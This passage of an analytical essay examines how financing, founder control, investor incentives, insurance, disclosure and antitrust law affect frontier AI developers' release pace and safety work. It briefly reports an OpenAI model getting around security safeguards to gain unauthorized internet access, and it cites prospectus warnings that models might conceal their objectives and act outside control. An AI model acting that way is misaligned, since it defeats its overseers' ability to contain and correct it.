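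Amodei's explanation for the delay is that AI progress had become too fast for safety work to keep up. He had already argued this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he also warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with the warning but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list. An industry-wide slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of its proposals for the industry but a weaker reason to be suspicious of a delay it imposed only on itself.

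The delay also went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect in October, when its S-1, as Mowshowitz read it, ruled out pacing the frontier alone. Its founders' voting control let them surprise shareholders without much fear of losing their jobs. OpenAI needed a new funding round, which might have made it hesitate, but it delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI later struggled to complete that round and lowered its target to $20 billion. MarketWatch, citing the Financial Times, linked this to worries about its valuation and its ability to raise cash, and did not mention the training delay.

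### DeepSeek before and after outside investors

DeepSeek is the closest thing to an experiment in which a developer relies first on its founder's money and later on investors'. From 2023 until June 2026, it was funded by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Having no investors to impress did not make it cautious about releases. In January 2025 it published the weights of its R1 model without publishing results from tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone could then download and modify the weights, and DeepSeek could not take them back if someone later found a serious problem.

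DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 that September, when the journal Nature printed its paper on the model. Nature reported that DeepSeek had added information about safety in response to peer reviewers. No funder is known to have requested this disclosure.

The state also affected DeepSeek's schedule before it owned any shares in the company. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that technical failures had then delayed the model. The officials wanted to reduce China's dependence on American chips, and the delay was unintended. It gave DeepSeek more time, but nothing suggests that the company used it for safety tests.

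Investors entering the June 2026 round had little chance to change these habits. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's managers told investors the company would put research ahead of short-term sales, and that Liang promised at least one group it would keep publishing its models openly. Most of the commercial investors had no votes and were funding Liang's plan, which already included open releases.

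Liang's behavior in July showed that he had a stronger position than DeepSeek's investors. DeepSeek was seeking at least another 10 billion yuan at a valuation of 480 billion yuan or more when it told some investors that it was suspending the deal. According to people who spoke to Fan and Li, Liang was partly frustrated by leaks of comments made to investors in the previous round. If he could put off investors over leaked remarks, he could presumably also refuse to hurry a release for them. Despite the suspension, DeepSeek had lined up a larger sum by October.

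No public report links the new money to a change in how DeepSeek tests or releases models, but it could have an effect later. DeepSeek wants to expand its computing capacity, and owning costly data centers would give it more reason to seek revenue. It has also begun preparing to go public. Liang's estimated fortune more than doubled to $36 billion after the first outside round, and much of it now depends on how investors value the company. If DeepSeek stops publishing its best models, it might be because it wants to charge for them, because Chinese officials want to keep them from foreigners, or because it thinks they are too dangerous. DeepSeek's explanation and the timing would be important evidence for telling these motives apart.

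### xAI's releases and its investors

Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking every AI developer to pause training its most powerful models for at least six months. He registered xAI as a company the same month. He has controlled it since then, while raising money from investors including venture firms, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and the Saudi investment company Kingdom Holding.

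In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised one within three months. It missed that deadline. On July 8 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. The next day, xAI released Grok 4, a more powerful model, without the customary report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. xAI published the report and the revised framework on August 20, six weeks after releasing the model.

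A more serious failure came that winter, when people used Grok to produce sexualized images of women and children from ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. On January 6, 2026, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, exceeding its $15 billion target. The investors included the Qatari fund and MGX.

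xAI restricted Grok's image tools only after governments had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. The investors may have committed their money before the scandal, so the round does not prove that they approved of xAI's conduct. None of them is known to have objected in public, though, and the harm to the people in the images did not stop xAI from raising more than it had asked for.

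Musk's own views explain xAI's behavior at least as well as its funding does. He wanted Grok to be less restrained than other chatbots, and xAI was trying to catch up with developers that had started years earlier. Investors who disliked this approach could decline to invest but could not replace him. Founder control, which protected DeepSeek's long-term research from impatient investors, also left Musk free to release advanced AI with little documentation despite his public fears about it.

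### Investors who asked for caution

No public record shows a state fund, sovereign investor or venture capital fund asking a frontier developer to release a model more slowly or do more safety work. MGX said that its investment in Anthropic would support safety research, but did not describe this as a condition. Investors may have made such requests privately, and one who persuaded a developer to wait might keep quiet to avoid alarming other shareholders. However, journalists have uncovered many other private conversations between these developers and their investors, including arguments about control, valuations and OpenAI's legal form.

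The clearest exceptions are funders whose main interest was safety. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, hoping to influence its approach to safety and governance, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky left in 2021, the year Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became a director. By the time Toner voted to dismiss Sam Altman, Microsoft had committed more than 400 times the amount of the foundation's grant.

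Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Two years later he signed the same open letter as Musk, publicly asking the whole industry to slow development. He did not make his funding depend on the request, and no major developer paused.

Sovereign investors have made milder requests of other technology companies. In 2024 Norway's sovereign fund supported a shareholder proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with about 37% of the vote. Apple was not a frontier developer, and the report would not have slowed any release.

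Governments have acted more forcefully when they were not investing. On June 12, 2026, the US government used its legal authority, rather than any shareholding, to order Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. They were still offline when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* appeared later that month. The essay distinguishes such an order from a pause in building the next model, since Anthropic could still train new models while its current ones were suspended.

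Employees have asked for more caution than investors have. In a letter quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be ready to slow development but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Many of them probably own shares that could lose value if governments used those tools. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, by contrast, the staff's demands had matched their financial interests.

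## Ways to change what financing rewards

Most investors in frontier developers gain nothing by asking for caution. Lawyers and economists have proposed ways to change what investors can earn or lose, or to make developers act more carefully whatever their investors want.

### Paying only after a safety test

Investors already hold back money until a company meets a target, and the target could be a safety test. A fund might promise a developer $10 billion but withhold half until an outside tester has checked its next model for dangerous abilities.

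In the earlier example, Fast is worth 250 to the lab's owners and Careful is worth 180. If skipping the test cost the lab 100 in funding, Fast would be worth 150 and the owners would choose Careful. Any loss above 70 would be enough. But the lab loses the full 100 only if nobody else will fund it. If another investor offers the same money on terms that cost the owners 20 more, Fast is still worth 230 and the owners would still choose it.

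If one investor sets a safety condition, a developer can seek money from many others. Anthropic had raised money from roughly 300 investors and OpenAI from roughly 230 by September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). A safety condition would therefore work best if many funders adopted it together, or if it came from a supplier whose chips the developer could not replace.

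SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI's restructuring suggests that conditions on money can influence even a leading developer. But contract terms can have unexpected effects, so no one should assume that a safety clause will work as intended. *Venture Capital Contract Design and Innovation* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied 741 early funding contracts of American startups and found that startups produced fewer patents when their investors had strong protection against losses, including participation rights. In Broughman and Wansley's example, participation rights led the founder to take more risk. Both findings could be right, because patents don't measure risk.

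The investor may also fail to enforce the condition. Once it has paid the first half, it owns a stake that loses value if the developer runs out of money, so it has a reason to waive the test or accept an easy one. A contract could reduce this risk by having a third party choose the tester.

In China, a national mandate could spread a testing condition widely, because guidance funds already pass reinvestment requirements down to private managers and companies. Local officials who need a successful local company might still accept a token test. In venture capital, limited partners would have to insist on the condition before committing money to a fund. The Qatar Investment Authority can wait for a test more easily than a ten-year fund can, but it competes for a place in each funding round, and much of the harm a test might prevent would occur outside Qatar.

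### Capping what investors can earn

OpenAI tried a different approach in 2019, when it limited what investors and employees could earn. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) explains that the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Later investors reportedly had lower caps, such as 20 times for the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

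A cap makes a long shot less attractive because it greatly reduces the payout from an enormous success without reducing the payout from a modest one. The table shows the average payout to the lab's owners, in billions of dollars, under different caps.

| Most the owners can receive | Careful | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 180 | 250 | Fast |
| 800 | 180 | 200 | Fast |
| 500 | 180 | 125 | Careful |
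| 100 | 90 | 25 | Careful |

The owners switch to Careful when the cap falls below 720. A cap of 100 times their investment may be far too high to change their choice. If they had paid 10 for the lab, the cap would be 1,000, and they could still collect everything Fast brings when it succeeds.

Weiss objects that a cap can also make investors oppose safety spending. In his example, two shareholders each own half of a startup worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the startup's value to $120 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits, or of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. An ordinary shareholder gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. A shareholder whose returns are capped at $50 million gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls, and so opposes it.

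This result depends on the safety feature being a gamble. Suppose instead that the startup will be worth either $120 million or $80 million, with equal probability, and that a safety feature would make it worth $98 million for certain. The ordinary shareholder's average payout would fall from $50 million to $49 million, while the capped shareholder's would rise from $45 million to $49 million. A cap therefore encourages safety measures that make the company's value more predictable and discourages those that make it less predictable.

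Weiss also objects that many AI investors can profit in ways that a cap does not limit. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units that Weiss cites, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals such as early access to technology. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic came with commitments to buy the investors' cloud services, ProMarket reports. If a cloud company invested $10 billion in a developer under a cap of twice its money, it could gain at most $10 billion on its shares. If it then sold the developer $100 billion of computing at a 20% profit, it would earn another $20 billion.

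Caps would affect venture funds the most. In the earlier example, capping the return on the one big winner at five times the investment would have cut the fund's receipts from $3 billion to $1 billion, just enough to repay its backers. Such funds would probably refuse a low cap, and OpenAI's investors pressed for the restructuring that removed its caps. Officials who run guidance funds do not keep the profits, so a cap would barely change their incentives. A sovereign investor would lose some of its return but keep its foothold in the industry.

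### Making owners pay for harm

A cap reduces the reward for a gamble, while liability makes the lab pay when its gamble hurts someone. If the lab's owners had to pay for all the external harm from Fast, Fast would be worth only 150 to them and they would choose Careful. But a lab can't pay more than it owns. If harm is equally likely whether Fast succeeds or fails, this limit reduces the expected payment from 100 to 12.5, as calculated earlier.

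Compulsory insurance could close much of this gap, because the lab must pay the premium before it knows whether it will succeed. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and are calculated as if insurers knew the odds and charged exactly the average cost of claims.

| Insurance the lab must buy | Premium | Expected payment from the lab's own assets | Value of Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
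| None | 0 | 12.5 | 237.5 | Fast |
| 500 | 25 | 12.5 | 212.5 | Fast |
| 1,000 | 50 | 12.5 | 187.5 | Fast |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 150 | Careful |

The lab gives up Fast only if it must buy more than $1.2 trillion of insurance. Insurers may be unable to supply anything close to that amount. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

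A smaller policy could still be worth having. Without insurance, the lab had no financial reason to spend 20 on removing the danger from Fast. With a policy of 500, removing the danger saves the premium of 25, so the lab spends the 20. It still chooses Fast, but Fast no longer endangers anyone.

This works only if the insurer can tell that the lab has become safer and lowers the premium in response. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives an encouraging example from commercial property, where owners in areas prone to natural disasters installed new roofs and made other improvements after premiums rose. An insurer can inspect a roof, and it has decades of records of storm damage to learn from. It has no such records for frontier models, and even their developers do not fully understand how they work.

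Thousands of companies may also rely on the same model, so one flaw could bring claims from all of them at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers could pass some of this risk to financial markets through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. But the payout may not match the damage if the contract defines the disaster badly.

Victims must also be able to show who hurt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. If victims of the lab's model could prove their case only one time in five, the premium for full insurance would fall from 100 to 20, and Fast would be worth 230.

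Liability reduces the value of a company's shares whether a venture fund or a government owns them. But an owner who can rescue the company may also shield it from the consequences. A city that owns part of a local developer might press courts or regulators to treat it leniently, while a foreign sovereign fund would usually have less influence over those institutions. For an official at a guidance fund, a ruinous lawsuit would be a loss of state assets, though China's 2025 guidelines on tolerating investment losses might limit the damage to the official's career.

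### Telling investors more

Insurers and cautious investors both need information that developers rarely publish. Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures, including quarterly spending on computing for each stage of training, for safety work and for running models. Developers would also report how often they tested their models against deliberate attacks and what they found. Investors could then see whether safety work's share of computing spending was shrinking, which they cannot learn from the accounts of Zhipu or MiniMax.

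To show how investors might respond, Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X).

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. (This λ is unrelated to the one used for common ownership.) Careful has a standard deviation of 60 and Fast has one of 433, so an investor prefers Careful if λ is above about 0.19. Tomei and colleagues argue that poor information can make investors act as if λ were lower than it is, especially during a boom, and that disclosure would correct this.

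That calculation includes the 2,000 in harm to outsiders only if the lab has to pay for it. Better information would help investors avoid their own losses, but it would also help them find the developer that spent the least on protecting outsiders.

Anthropic's listing shows that investors may buy shares despite frightening disclosures. Nolan reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages covered risks, including the danger that the company's models might conceal their objectives and act outside its control. The offering still set a record. Buyers may have heard these warnings before, or expected governments and rival developers to face the same catastrophe whether or not investors bought shares.

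If investors rewarded a high share of spending on safety, a developer could raise that share by counting its spam filters and customer-service tests as safety spending, without doing any more work. Tomei and colleagues call this danger "safety washing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate their environmental record. They think a standard definition and outside audits would help. Auditors could check fairly easily how many chips a team used, but would find it harder to judge the quality of its research.

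Tomei and colleagues cite BP as a case where investors demanded better safety and fuller disclosure. But those demands came after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion, and five years after the explosion at its Texas City refinery. Investors had a reason to act because BP paid for much of the damage.

Detailed reports would also burden small companies. According to research that Tomei and colleagues cite, tripling a startup's compliance costs could turn a 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. They want requirements to grow with company size, which would suit frontier developers, since few are small.

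Listing rules would first apply to developers with public shareholders, including the state-backed Zhipu. A venture fund or sovereign investor in an unlisted company can ask for the same figures privately, as Zhipu's early investors could, but has no duty to share them. DeepSeek would have had nobody to report to while Liang was paying for everything.

### Rules for developers and their customers

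Governments could require safety work instead of relying on investors to reward it. In Tsoy's model, where a developer sells its AI to competing firms such as travel agencies, a rule's effect depends on who has to obey it.

Suppose each agency wants a total of 10 units of safety training for the AI it uses. The developer provides 4 and the agency adds 6. If a regulator makes the developer provide 7, the agency cuts its own training to 3 and the total stays at 10. The table applies Tsoy's results to this case.

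| Intervention | Developer's training | Each agency's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Minimum of 7 for the developer's model | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Minimum of 12 for the developer's model | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Minimum of 12 for the agency's finished product | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Higher fines for accidents | 4 | Rises | Rises |
| Subsidy for agencies | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Moderate subsidy for the developer | Rises | Falls | 10 |

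A moderate rule or subsidy for the developer therefore changes who does the safety training but not how safe the product is. Agencies gain because the developer does more of the training they would otherwise do themselves.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the same logic suggests a different result. If no agency would pay to prevent a particular danger, the agencies have no training of their own to cut, so every unit of training the regulator demanded from the developer would add to the total. Rules for developers may therefore be most useful against the dangers that their customers ignore.

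Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce these rules perfectly, which is optimistic because the industry doesn't agree on how to measure dangerous abilities. Strict rules also reduce profits and may lead agencies to stop using AI or the developer to leave the market. Subsidies avoid these problems but cost the government money.

These rules apply no matter who owns the company, but owners differ in how long they will accept the cost. Alphabet or a committed state investor could support a developer through several unprofitable years, while a venture fund near the end of its term might want to sell. A state owner could also weaken enforcement, as some local governments in China seem to have done with coal mines.

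### Owners of several rivals

Many investors could in principle slow the race between developers because they own shares in more than one. Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, but The Philadelphia Inquirer, using PitchBook data, counts at least 95 investors that have backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV reports that many of them have also invested in xAI.

Such an owner might prevent the kind of race described in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019), in which developers cut safety to overtake one another and could keep cutting until winning was barely worth it.

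Some evidence suggests that shared owners hold companies back. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) tracked individual drug projects at startups. When a venture firm owned two rivals, it tended to withhold money from the one that was behind and delay its projects. The effect was stronger where research was more expensive. An earlier draft by Li, Liu and Taylor found the effect only in limited circumstances, such as in markets with few competitors and among investors with larger stakes.

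Frontier AI has few competitors and very expensive research, but most investors that back more than one developer own small stakes. When Facebook went public, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on its board. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to back both OpenAI and Anthropic, instead asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for permission to invest in both, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An investor that needs the founders' permission to invest has little power to make them slow down.

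Other research suggests the opposite. Leccese found that startups raised more money when one of their investors had already backed a company in the same line of business. In *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, Grennan and Lowry (2024) expect shared investors to speed up technology by spreading knowledge and resources.

Even if investors with stakes in several AI developers behaved as shared owners did in the drug industry, they would withhold money from the weaker developer rather than make the leader more careful. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%. Owners would reduce the danger much more by getting all the teams to agree on safety, but American law makes that difficult.

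The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as automatically illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to four ways developers might pause when a model proves dangerous.

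| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any model fails a test | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
| Each hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
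| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

By the same reasoning, a fund is probably safe if it refuses on its own to finance a faster schedule, but if it tells two of its companies that each will slow down if the other does, it is helping them reach an agreement.

This danger became real on September 18, 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX division that contains the former xAI). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the alleged agreement was made largely in public. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation, and the leaders of the other three companies responded favorably the same day.

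Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They argue that competition makes each company answer for its own safety, and that a joint slowdown would let companies avoid that responsibility.

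As of October 3, no court had allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, so the subscribers could well lose. But the prospect of years in court could discourage developers and their shared investors from even lawful discussions. Anthropic avoided this problem in November by deciding on its own to delay training, but that left its rivals free to continue.

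Venture and sovereign investors face much the same obstacle in the United States. MGX, which has stakes in three competing American developers, would have to be especially careful about what it told each of them. The Chinese government can order its developers to slow down without asking them to agree. Its guidance funds are less likely to arrange a slowdown as shareholders, because the cities that back them each want a leading developer of their own.
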